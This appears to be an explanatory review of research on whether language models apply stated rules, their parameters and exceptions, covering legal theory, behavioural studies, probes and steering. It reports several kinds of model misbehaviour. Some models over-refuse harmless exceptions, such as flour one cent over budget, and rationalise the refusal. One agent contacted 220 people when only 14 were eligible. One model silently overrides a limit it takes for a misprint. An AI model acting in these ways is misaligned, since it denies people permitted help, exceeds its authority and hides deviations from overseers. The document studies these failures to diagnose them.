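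Frederick Schauer accepted that rules sometimes give poor results but defended following them anyway. A restaurant's ban on dogs, for example, rests on the generalisation that dogs disturb diners. The ban keeps out some quiet dogs and lets in some noisy parrots. But if the staff could ignore it whenever it failed to serve its purpose, they would be deciding every case by the purpose, and the ban would make no difference. For Schauer, a rule has force only if it gives people a reason to follow it even when doing so leads to a worse result. Following rules in this way makes decisions more predictable, saves officials time, and limits the power of people with poor judgement. He allowed that an especially strong reason could still outweigh a rule.

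The flour scenario raises Schauer's question, because $10.01 is plainly more than $10 and the only issue is whether to follow the limit. The torn shirt scenario also raises Hart's question, because the meaning of "original condition" is unclear.

Legal theorists also distinguish rules from *standards*. "Pay no more than $10" is a rule, and "pay a reasonable price" is a standard. Whoever writes a rule settles most of its content in advance, while a standard leaves more to the person who applies it. Past decisions can make a standard more specific. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of the US test that allowed the government to restrict speech posing a "clear and present danger". The phrase means little without the facts of the cases in which courts have applied it.

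A *principal*, the person or organisation a model acts for, has good reason to want a strict rule when many people must receive equal treatment, when a law sets the limit or when mistakes are hard to undo. Income limits for benefits are an example. Most participants in the exceptions study would have given food stamps to the family with $151, but a caseworker usually has no authority to waive a legal limit. Strict rules also help when a model might interpret a vague purpose too broadly. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an agent whose job included contacting people in a firm's records. When the researchers removed the explicit constraints and left a vague statement of purpose, the agent contacted up to 220 people, although only 14 were eligible.

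A standard makes more sense when cases vary in ways nobody can list beforehand, the stakes are low and the purpose is obvious, as with the friend who wants flour. She could also write the flexibility into the rule: "Pay up to $10, or up to $10.50 if nothing cheaper is available." A tester can then vary the tolerance as a parameter.

### Whether models consider a rule's purpose

Models respond to a rule's purpose when asked whether someone broke the rule. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used cases structured like Fuller's two sleepers. In one set, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noise. Bringing a noisy dog violates both the letter and the purpose of the rule, bringing a guide dog violates only the letter, bringing a squawking parrot violates only the purpose, and having a quiet lunch with a friend violates neither. Other sets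 used rules about vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals.

In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the person in each case had broken the rule. Some of the cases were new, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The rule's letter and its purpose both affected the ratings given by people and by every model. On the older, published cases, breaking the letter raised people's ratings by 3.1 points and the models' by 3.1 to 4.2. On the new cases, it raised people's ratings by 2.8 points and the models' by 2.6 to 3.5. Some models therefore gave the letter more weight than people did.

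The last experiment used more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A rule's letter and its purpose again both mattered. More reasoning made no detectable difference for most of the models, but Claude Sonnet 5 gave the letter somewhat less weight when it reasoned more.

These results are compatible with the exceptions study, because deciding whether someone broke a rule is different from deciding what to do about it. A shopper can agree that $10.01 breaks the limit and buy the flour anyway. A model can likewise classify a guide dog as harmless and still refuse to admit it.

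When a rule includes exceptions, a model also has to recognise when they apply. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, had six inexpensive models judge support conversations against rules such as one on giving advice, with an exception for clients who have asked for it. In the 36 cases where the client only hinted at the exceptional situation, the share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with Korean rules to 92% for GPT-5.4 nano with English ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed it in 65% of verdicts with English rules and 78% with Korean ones. Claude drafted the cases and no person labelled them, so the results show how much current models differ but not which of them is right.

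Literalism may also be less common with vague rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared judge models' default verdicts with their verdicts under narrow and broad readings of the same rule. Most models leaned towards the broad reading, although this varied by rule. The rules included "minimize existential risks for humanity", which is much closer to a standard than to a price limit.

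### Attempts to make models more flexible

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was telling the models to decide within an ethical framework: consequentialism (judging an act by its outcomes), deontology (by duties) or virtue ethics (by the character it expresses). This hardly helped. With virtue ethics, refusal rates still differed significantly from people's in every version for Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout, all but two for GPT-4o and all but eight for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

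GPT-4o could justify refusing to buy the $10.01 flour under any of the frameworks. Its consequentialist justification was that going over the budget might upset the friend, and its virtue ethics justification was that buying the flour would be a small breach of integrity. The frameworks don't specify how much one cent matters, so a model that already tends to refuse can use any of them to defend that answer.

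The researchers then had a model write out several steps of moral reasoning before answering, a form of chain-of-thought prompting. Its average distance from the human refusal rate fell only from 45.3 to 40.6 points. The number of versions with a significant difference fell from 60 to 51, but this is weak evidence of improvement because smaller samples produce fewer significant differences. According to the methods section, this test used only ten requests per version, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary prompts. The paper names GPT-4o-mini in the results and GPT-4o in the methods, so it is unclear which model the figures describe.

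Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on people's answers to one scenario each, using either the yes-or-no answers alone or the answers with people's explanations. These are the average distances from the human refusal rates:

| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on explanations | Trained on explanations, new scenarios |
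|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 points | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 points | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

Training on explanations helped GPT-4o much more than training on bare answers, even though it received only 50 explanations per scenario, compared with 303 answers. After training on the flour scenario, it almost always bought the flour at $10.01, with comments such as "It's only a penny more". For Gemini, bare answers worked slightly better, so the paper's claim that explanations were critical holds for only one of the two models. GPT-4o's figures are also less complete because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets. They cover four scenarios for answers and five for explanations, whereas the figure before training covers all ten.

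The last column is the most informative, because in the two before it the models answered questions they had been trained on. Oddly, Gemini did better on new scenarios than on familiar ones, which averaging may explain. In a related test, the researchers averaged the refusal rates of the separately trained copies before comparing them with people. If they did the same here, opposite errors would cancel out. For example, if half of the people refuse, a copy that always refuses and a copy that never does are each off by 50 percentage points, but their average matches the human rate.

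The researchers also checked whether the trained models had simply learned to refuse less. They shuffled the six versions in every possible way and compared the models' refusal rates with people's. The shuffled orders did not match people better than the true one. The models therefore made more exceptions where people did, although even a weak tendency to do so could pass the test.

A model trained this way may make exceptions that its operator does not want. For example, it learns from the food-stamp answers to approve a family over the income limit. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that strict adherence may be better when exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many people, but they did not test whether the trained models stayed strict in such cases. Their participants were members of the public, and professionals might follow policies more closely.

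Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried to get a similar effect from a prompt alone. The prompt tells the model to identify the user's goal and the rule, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, compare the consequences of following and breaking it, and then decide. GPT-4o gave the intended answer in 19 of 20 scenarios with this prompt, 16 with an ordinary prompt, and 15 when told to think step by step.

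With so few scenarios, the difference of three could be chance. Khan also chose the intended answers without asking any participants. Each scenario sets a literal rule against common sense, so a model that broke every rule might have scored 100%. The prompt lists budgets as an example of soft guidelines, which largely gives away the answer to a scenario about a laptop that costs $1.50 more than the budget. The one miss was a refusal to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance, and Khan considers that refusal better than the intended answer.

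GPT-4o scored 16 out of 20 with an ordinary prompt, which would be unlikely if it were generally unable to make exceptions. Its rigidity in the earlier study probably depended partly on the scenarios and their wording.

### Definitions that models keep using

Models can also follow a rule after an explicit instruction to ignore it. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) asked nine models to translate Mandarin sentences into English. Each prompt redefined a familiar noun, such as changing the meaning of the word for "butterfly" to "red grape". In one version, they told the model to use its knowledge of Mandarin and ignore any newly created rule about words, and in another they told it to use the definition even if it conflicted with standard Mandarin.

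Comparing the two versions shows how much the models respond to the instruction. A perfect model would use the new meaning 0% of the time in the version that says to ignore it and 100% of the time in the other. The nine models together used it 59.7% of the time in the first and 84.5% in the second. Seven of the nine used it in more than half of their translations even when instructed to ignore it.

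In a second experiment, where both meanings fitted the sentence, the models still used the new meaning 63.4% of the time when told to ignore it. The need to make sense of the sentence therefore doesn't fully explain their behaviour, though it may have contributed in the first experiment, where some sentences made sense only with the new meaning. The prompt may also have been confusing, because it contains an instruction to ignore new rules immediately followed by a new rule. A model might treat the inclusion of a definition as a sign that the user wants it used.

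GPT-5.5's results suggest that the instruction to ignore the definition is clear enough. When given that instruction, GPT-5.5 used the new meaning 29.1% of the time without reasoning and never with reasoning. With reasoning, it still used the new meaning more than 99% of the time in the four versions of the prompt that didn't include the instruction. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which then used the new meaning almost always, even when the prompt told them not to.

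These models replaced a word's meaning much more readily than the models in earlier experiments swapped plus and minus. But a translation needs only one substitution, whereas a program may need many. A tendency to use whatever specific rule is in the prompt could also contribute to the refusals in the flour scenario, but neither study tests this.

Wu and colleagues recommend leaving out dictionary entries known to be unsuitable. The same precaution makes sense for policies. An agency that raises an income limit should delete the old figure from the prompt, because the model may not follow an instruction to ignore it.

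### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has a level of authority, and when instructions conflict the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of the one with higher authority. The Model Spec's top-level rules also tell the model to act within an agreed scope of autonomy. In the flour case, the purchase would break the letter of the friend's instruction but probably fit its spirit, though spending more than the agreed amount may still exceed the model's authority.

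In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules cannot anticipate every situation. It reserves absolute prohibitions for a few severe harms. Like Schauer, Anthropic says that rules are predictable, and it adds that they make a model harder to manipulate. It also asks Claude to follow a business's instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, even an unstated one. This would favour applying an ordinary returns policy. Both companies therefore let a model consider a rule's purpose, but neither a reference to "spirit" nor a preference for judgement determines how large an overrun the model may accept.

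Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec describe what a developer wants, and models may behave differently. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. The results of such tests can depend on whether the grader sees a rule alone or within the full set. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared judge models' verdicts under these two conditions. The verdicts differed significantly for 65% to 79% of rules, depending on the judge model, and were almost always more lenient when the judge saw the full set. The rules applied more leniently included those on letter and spirit and on the scope of autonomy.

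Telling a model to make no exceptions to a rule does not always make it follow the rule more strictly. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) worded an operator's rule at three levels of strictness and tested each against a user request that contradicted it. Average compliance rose from 78.3% at the lowest level to 93.2% at the middle one, then fell to 85.0% at the strictest. DeepSeek V3.1's compliance fell from 88.6% at the middle level to 41.1% at the strictest, while Qwen 3 235B's rose at every step. The same wording can therefore make one model stricter and another more lenient, so an operator who changes models has to test it again.

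## Finding out why a parameter was ignored

A model's verdict might stay the same after someone changes the rule for any of several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. A shorter prompt helps if the software cut the rule off, but it won't stop the model from relying on a figure from its training. If the model made an arithmetic error, a calculator helps, though not if the model treated the new value as a typing error.

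### Five explanations for an unchanged verdict

The facts alone may be enough to decide the case, as they were for the household on $900 a month, so the tester would need a different one. Sadhu and colleagues used their rule-necessity control to look for cases where the facts aren't enough.

The clause stating the rule may have been missing from the model's input, or the model may have overlooked it among many others. The model may also have read the rule but still followed what it learned in training, as models often did with programs that swapped the meanings of plus and minus. Or it may have used the new value but made a mistake at another step, such as miscounting the amount it compares with the limit or writing "yes" where the instructions called for "no".

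The model may also have treated the new rule as a mistake, or as improper, and answered as if the rule were different. For example, a speed limit of 250 miles an hour outside a school is probably a misprint for 25, and a model that applies 25 for that reason has still parsed the rule correctly.

| Explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts decide the case | Work out the required verdict under both versions, by arithmetic or with annotators | Both versions require the same verdict |
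| The model did not read the rule | Inspect the prompt as the model received it, then put the clause alone next to the question | The clause is missing, or the verdict changes once the clause stands alone |
| The prior won | Sweep the parameter, then use the same numbers in an invented setting that has no familiar value | No stated value changes the verdict in the familiar setting, but the model follows the rule in the invented one |
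| Another step failed | Sweep the parameter, then supply the intermediate result | The verdict switches at the wrong value, but at the right one when the prompt supplies the result |
| The model treated the change as a mistake or improper | Try moderate values, then state that the change is intended | The model follows moderate values, and follows the extreme one after the confirmation |

If the model can correctly repeat the limit when asked, it received the clause. As with LPG's citations, this does not show that the verdict depends on the clause.

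A model may ignore a stated value because its prior favors a familiar one or because it treats the stated value as a mistake. These causes are easy to confuse, because the model uses a familiar value in both cases. Testing a range of values helps to separate them, because a model that treats odd values as misprints should still follow any value that looks plausible. Adding a sentence to confirm that the value is intended requires a control, since the sentence repeats the number and may work only by making it more prominent.

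Several causes can also operate at once. If a model both misses the clause and miscalculates the income, fixing either problem alone may leave the verdict unchanged, and the tester might wrongly dismiss both explanations. It is safer to fix all the problems together and then reintroduce them one at a time.

### A library card, from start to finish

In this invented example, a library uses a model to decide whether to suspend borrowers' cards. Under the prompt's rules, the model should suspend a card when unpaid fines reach $10, and the fine is 50 cents a day for each late book. A borrower returned three books 16 days late, so she owes 3 × 16 × $0.50 = $24. The library then raises the limit to $100. Her card should now stay open, but the model still suspends it in all ten runs.

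The facts don't decide the case, because $24 requires a different verdict under each limit and no other clause applies. The tester next inspects the prompt as the model received it and finds the whole clause there. Putting that clause directly above the question, without the rest of the policy, changes nothing. The tester then sweeps the limit:

| Limit in the prompt | Required verdict | Model's verdict |
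|---|---|---|
| $10 | suspend | suspend |
| $20 | suspend | suspend |
| $25 | keep open | keep open |
| $50 | keep open | keep open |
| $90 | keep open | keep open |
| $100 | keep open | suspend |

The verdict switches between limits of $20 and $25, as it should for a debt of $24, so the model reads the limit and calculates the fine correctly. If it relied on a remembered limit of $10, it would suspend the card in every row. It gets only the $100 limit wrong, possibly because $100 looks like $10 with an extra zero.

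The model could be misreading the number or treating it as a misprint. When the tester asks in separate runs what the rule requires as written, the model quotes $100 and replies that the card should stay open, so misreading is unlikely. The tester then adds the sentence "The library's board approved the limit of $100 in March", and the model keeps the card open in all ten runs. With a control sentence, "The limit of $100 is in US dollars", it still suspends the card in nine of ten runs. Repeating the number therefore doesn't explain the improvement, and the best remaining explanation is that the model treats $100 as a mistake.

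The library can solve the immediate problem by leaving the confirming sentence in the prompt. It should probably also tell the model to report any value that looks wrong, because the next odd value may really be a misprint. If the model silently corrects the rule, the librarian sees only the word "suspend" and has no reason to check the limit.

### What a probe of the activations measures

Researchers can also look for the rule's influence in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 of them for every token at each layer, or stage of processing. A *probe* is a simple formula that predicts something from these numbers.

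The probe in Sadhu and colleagues' rule audit needs only cases with known labels. The researchers record the activations at the last token of each case, average them separately for compliant and violating cases, and subtract one average from the other:

d = (a₊ − a₋) / ‖a₊ − a₋‖

Here a₊ is the average of the activations for compliant cases and a₋ the average for violating ones. Dividing by the length of the difference gives *d* a length of 1, and *d* points from violating cases towards compliant ones. A new case with activations *a* gets the score a · d, which measures how far they lie along that direction. The researchers use the layer at which this score best separates held-out cases. The direction predicts the correct label rather than the model's own verdict, but the two mostly agree in models that are about 90% accurate.

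The researchers then deleted, swapped or negated the rule and measured how far each score moved, as a percentage of the model's average score (ignoring its sign). They also checked whether the domains whose scores moved most had the most flipped verdicts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the 20 domains came in the same order on both measures.

| Model | Average movement after edits | Correlation with flip rates |
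|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.7% | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.0% | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.9% | −0.03 |

None of the correlations is statistically significant, but with 20 domains only a correlation above about 0.45 would be. The two measures also rank the edits differently. Negating the rule changed the score least in every model, while deleting it flipped the fewest verdicts overall.

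Sadhu and colleagues interpret movements of 13% to 23% as limited sensitivity along this direction. These percentages are hard to interpret because the size of the score depends on where zero happens to lie. Suppose there are only two activations, which average (5, 2) in compliant cases and (3, 2) in violating ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the direction is (1, 0) and the score is the first number. If an edit to the rule moves a case from (5, 2) to (4.4, 6), its score falls by 0.6, or 12%. But the two groups' average scores are only 2 points apart, so the score has moved 30% of the way from one average to the other. Movement as a share of that gap would be a better measure.

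The second activation in the example tripled, and the probe did not detect the change at all. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could represent the rule along another direction, at another layer or at the tokens of the rule itself. Their detector audit gives some evidence that this happens. In the audit, a probe identified from the activations whether a rule was on the same topic as the case, with an AUROC of 0.90. It did so along a direction unrelated to compliance, so the activations carried some information about the rule that the compliance direction did not measure.

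Applying a rule requires combining it with the case, so information about the topic is not enough. On the crossed benchmark, where neither the rule nor the scenario alone reveals the answer, the standard compliance direction scored between 0.50 and 0.54, close to guessing. Probes trained on the benchmark itself did somewhat better. The best, on Qwen3-8B, reached 0.67 and got all four verdicts right in 11% of the groups, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The model may have barely combined rule and case by that point, or it may have combined them in a form that these simple probes could not detect.

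### A judgement that survives a change of question

A model can also form a correct judgement and then express it wrongly. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by changing how models had to answer while keeping the item they assessed the same. For example, models were asked whether a proposed answer was correct in one version and whether it was incorrect in another. In other versions, they had to reply "No" if the answer was correct.

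They built a probe much as Sadhu and colleagues did, from the average activations for correct and incorrect answers under the ordinary question. Its AUROC was 0.815 under that question but only 0.650 under the negated one. The drop could mean that the judgement had changed, or that the activations just before the reply mix the judgement with the word the model is about to write.

To separate the two, Jang and colleagues recorded the activations for the same item under two instructions and subtracted one set from the other. Since the item was identical, the difference had to come from the instruction. Across many items, most of these differences lay along a few directions, typically about eight. The researchers removed those directions from the probe and tested it on instructions they had not used to find them:

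| Instruction | Model's own verdict | Original probe | Probe without the instruction directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 |
| Negated question | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

The corrected probe was nearly as accurate as under the ordinary question. Its accuracy also recovered when the task was to judge whether one statement follows from another (from 0.504 to 0.827 under negation) and whether a response is safe (from 0.480 to 0.891).

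A more direct test used the models' own verdicts in place of the correct labels. Where a model gave contradictory verdicts to the ordinary and negated questions, the corrected probe still predicted the ordinary verdict from the activations under the negated question, with an AUROC of 0.953. This is good evidence that in many of these cases the model's assessment stayed the same and the model only failed to express it correctly. Consistent with this, the original probe worked about equally well halfway through the layers under the ordinary question, the negated one and the version where "No" means correct, and a gap appeared only in later layers.

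The probe may partly detect something other than a response to the question. At the end of the proposed answer, before the model had received any question about it, a probe already reached 0.741, about three-quarters of the way from guessing to the later figure of 0.818. The model may assess its own answers unprompted, or the probe may detect features that merely accompany wrong answers, such as an unusual topic. But when the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations, the verdict shifted towards "correct" in all 14 combinations of model and test set under the ordinary question, so the direction has some causal influence on what the model answers.

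The study is relevant to tests of rules because it shows that a wrong verdict after a negation is weak evidence that a model misjudged the case. However, negating a question should leave the judgement unchanged, while a new income limit should change it for some households. The same method could test whether it does. If the corrected probe's prediction changed for a household with an income between the old and new limits but the verdict stayed the same, the model would have failed to express its judgement. If neither changed, the new limit probably never affected the judgement. The experiments covered only yes-or-no judgements and models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so longer decisions may work differently.

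### Where models choose between the prompt and memory

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of a model that determines whether its answer follows the prompt or what it learned in training when the two conflict. Their prompts combine a question with a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely on it. In this example, a model gets credit only if it answers France when told to ignore the statement and England when told to rely on it.

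The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on this task and copied activations between runs that differed only in the instruction. Attention components move information between tokens, and copying their output in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from one source to the other. The statement's answer became likely only after layer 24. This suggests the middle layers determine which source to use and later layers retrieve the answer.

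Minder and colleagues then found a single direction at layer 16 that controls the choice. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the activations' value along this direction to 6 to make the model use the statement, or to −6 to make it answer from memory. The trained model got 83% of the pairs right this way, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The same direction worked in the ordinary version of the model, which had not been trained on the task and got 73% right. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

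An income limit is a harder test than most of these tasks because the model has to compare the limit with an income instead of only copying an answer. The study also included arithmetic problems in which the prompt redefined part of the calculation. For example, if 5 is redefined as 9, (5 + 1)/2 equals 5 instead of 3. The models generally did worse on these problems than when the prompt stated the final answer. Even a model that relies on the prompt may therefore fail to carry the new value through the calculation, as with a redefined π and the circumference of a circle.

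Smaller components have been less reliable as controls. Each layer has many *attention heads*, and several studies identified individual heads that favour either the prompt or memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites later experiments by Li and colleagues in which such heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict, so adjusting a single head may not reliably steer a model. It also reports that the effects of several adjustments don't simply add up. According to *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), finding different heads for two tasks does not prove that the tasks rely on separate mechanisms.

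*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies a related method to a rule with stated parameters. The model Alpaca must say yes only if a price lies between two bounds, such as $1.30 and $8.55. The researchers wrote down four possible procedures for the task and tested each by swapping internal values between examples. Suppose the model separately checks whether the price is above the lower bound. For a price of $3.50, the model should answer yes. If the researchers replace the result of that check with the result from a $0.90 run, the answer should change to no.

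Unlike counting flipped verdicts, this method could show which comparison a model makes. But it needs a model that usually gets the answer right. The researchers had to keep the gap between the two bounds within $2.50 to $7.50 because Alpaca made errors outside that range. The method is therefore better at explaining how a model uses a parameter than why it ignores one.

### Turning reliance on the prompt up or down

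Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, control a large model without touching its activations. They train one small model to answer from the prompt and another to answer from memory. At each step, they add the difference between the small models' scores for every possible next token to the large model's scores:

adjusted score = L + α(P − N)

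L is the large model's score, P is the score from the small model that follows the prompt, and N is the score from the small model that follows memory. Raising α (alpha) makes the large model rely more on the prompt, and a negative value makes it rely more on memory. In the library example, suppose the large model gives "suspend" a score of 3 and "keep" a score of 2. If P − N is −1 for "suspend" and 1.5 for "keep", then at α = 0.5 the scores become 2.5 and 2.75, and the verdict changes from "suspend" to "keep".

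Wang and colleagues tested this with questions that the large model had answered correctly from memory. They supplied a text that supported a different answer and offered both answers as options. Their score counts the questions on which the model chose the text's answer and gives more weight to harder ones. These are the results on one of their two question sets:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt telling it to follow the text | With the two small models |
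|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 38.1 | 53.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.6 | 52.3 | 89.3 |

With the ordinary prompt, Llama-3-70B followed the text 49% of the time for rarely mentioned subjects but only 36% of the time for the most common ones. A stronger prior for common subjects would produce this difference, which supports the view that it is harder to redefine a familiar symbol than to replace last year's income limit.

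The answer given in the text always counted as correct, so a model that copied any statement in the prompt would have scored 100. A model adjusted in this way might accept a false claim in an applicant's letter as readily as the rule. To test for this, some questions should contain a statement the model should ignore, as in the paired task from Minder and colleagues.

### Interventions as causal evidence

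If changing one part of the process makes a model apply the new parameter, that part probably contributed to the failure. Sadhu and colleagues tried two such changes on cases where none of their edits to the rule had altered Llama-3.3-70B's verdict.

In the first, the model had to copy the most relevant clause before giving a verdict. This did not significantly improve any model's accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell by 2.8 percentage points. The new prompt also contained the full rule, while the old one had included only its first 300 characters, so the test combined two changes that one might expect to help.

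However, accuracy was the wrong outcome to measure. The two models with reported starting accuracy on these cases were already about 92% right, largely because the answer can be guessed from the scenario without the rule. Even if quoting the clause made a model rely entirely on the rule, its accuracy could hardly rise. A better experiment would edit the rule in both prompts and count how often the model changes its answer when the edit requires it, with and without the quotation.

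The researchers also added the compliance direction to the activations of two Llama models as they generated a verdict. Steering towards "compliant" never improved accuracy significantly. Steering away from it tended to reduce accuracy. The largest drop was from 79.2% to 73.3%, for Llama-3.3-70B on cases where its verdicts had been sensitive to the edits. The researchers did not correct these comparisons for the 16 tests involved. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because the added direction pushes every case towards the same verdict, regardless of the rule. It can make a model more lenient, but it doesn't make the model use the limit. The direction that Minder and colleagues found is a more promising target, because it controls which source of information the model uses.

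Restructuring the prompt had a clearer effect in another setting. In *Compile, Don't Memorize*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models convert a long document into a checklist of rules, exact terms and output requirements before answering questions about it. Programs then checked each draft answer, and the model revised any with at least two apparent violations. The test had 1,899 tasks, each with 5 to 20 requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them.

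| Model | Ordinary prompt | Checklist and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.4% | 21.4% |
| GLM-5 | 16.1% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 11.9% | 12.4% |

The gain for Qwen3-Next-80B, which uses the fewest parameters at a time, is not statistically significant. For Kimi K2.5, removing the checklist lowered the score by 3.1 points and removing the revision step lowered it by 1.3, so listing the rules mattered most. Extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gains, because a rival method used more than five times as many tokens as the checklist system and left Kimi K2.5's score almost unchanged, at 15.5%.

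The checklist system gained 20 to 27 points on legal and regulatory tasks. The model and the rules were the same in both conditions, so some of the original failures must have occurred because the model overlooked or mishandled rules it could apply. The checklist system did worse than an ordinary prompt on open-ended tasks such as simulations, and Kimi K2.5 still failed nearly four-fifths of all tasks when using it. Qi and colleagues did not vary the rules, so the study cannot show whether a checklist makes verdicts follow a changed parameter.

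Training can improve verdicts without making them depend on the rule. In the detector audit, Sadhu and colleagues trained a model to give correct compliance verdicts, which raised its accuracy from 67% to 93%. They then fitted their probe to the trained model with and without the rule in the text. Deleting the rule did not significantly reduce the probe's performance in any of the six comparisons. One would expect this, because the training cases allowed the model to succeed from the scenario alone.

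Training that rewards different answers for the same facts is more likely to work. Minder and colleagues paired each question with both instructions, and Llama-3.1-8B reached about 90% after 2,048 examples. Fine-tuning on human explanations also changed how often models made exceptions to a policy, though the aim was to make them follow the limit less strictly.

### Whether the model could have applied the rule

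A failed test shows that a model did not apply the rule under the conditions of that test. One good result under other conditions can show that the model is able to apply it. Llama-3.1-8B seemed unable to do so on the crossed benchmark until it reasoned before answering, and Haiku 5.5's errors on the bankruptcy problems disappeared once the prompt no longer supplied misleading amounts.

With help, the model must succeed too often for luck to explain it, and the help must not perform the step being tested. If the tester wants to know whether the model can compare a debt with a limit, it is fair to tell the model that the borrower owes $24, but not that $24 is below the $100 limit, because that leaves only the last step.

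Training complicates the inference because it may create an ability that the model lacked before. Minder and colleagues' results suggest that this was not the main effect in their task. When they put ten examples in the prompt instead of training the model, it reached about 88%, almost the same as after training. Ten examples can hardly have taught it how to look up a fact in a sentence, so they probably showed it which of its existing abilities to use. On problems that required another step of reasoning, the model did much worse with the ten examples but only slightly worse after training, so training may have added a new ability there.

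A tester can conclude that a model cannot apply a rule only if the model still fails after other explanations have been ruled out. The prompt should place the complete clause next to the question, use a setting where the parameter has no familiar value, and state that the rule is intended. It should also supply any intermediate results and give the model room to reason. If the model's verdicts still don't follow the parameter across many cases and repeated runs, inability is the most plausible explanation. But the conclusion applies only to that model with that kind of help, because the model might succeed with another prompt or a tool.

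A model may also be able to apply a rule to short inputs but not to long ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually applied swapped symbols correctly in short programs, so its failures on the longest ones don't show that it can't apply such a rule at all. Dai and Fan's counting experiments come closer to showing a real inability, because neither a prior nor a missing clause can explain the errors on long lists.

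To choose a remedy, the library needs to know whether the model could have given the right verdict with a better prompt, though this makes no difference to the borrower whose card was suspended. If the model can apply the limit, rewording the prompt may be enough. If it can't, the library should use ordinary code to compare the fines with the limit, or switch to a different model.
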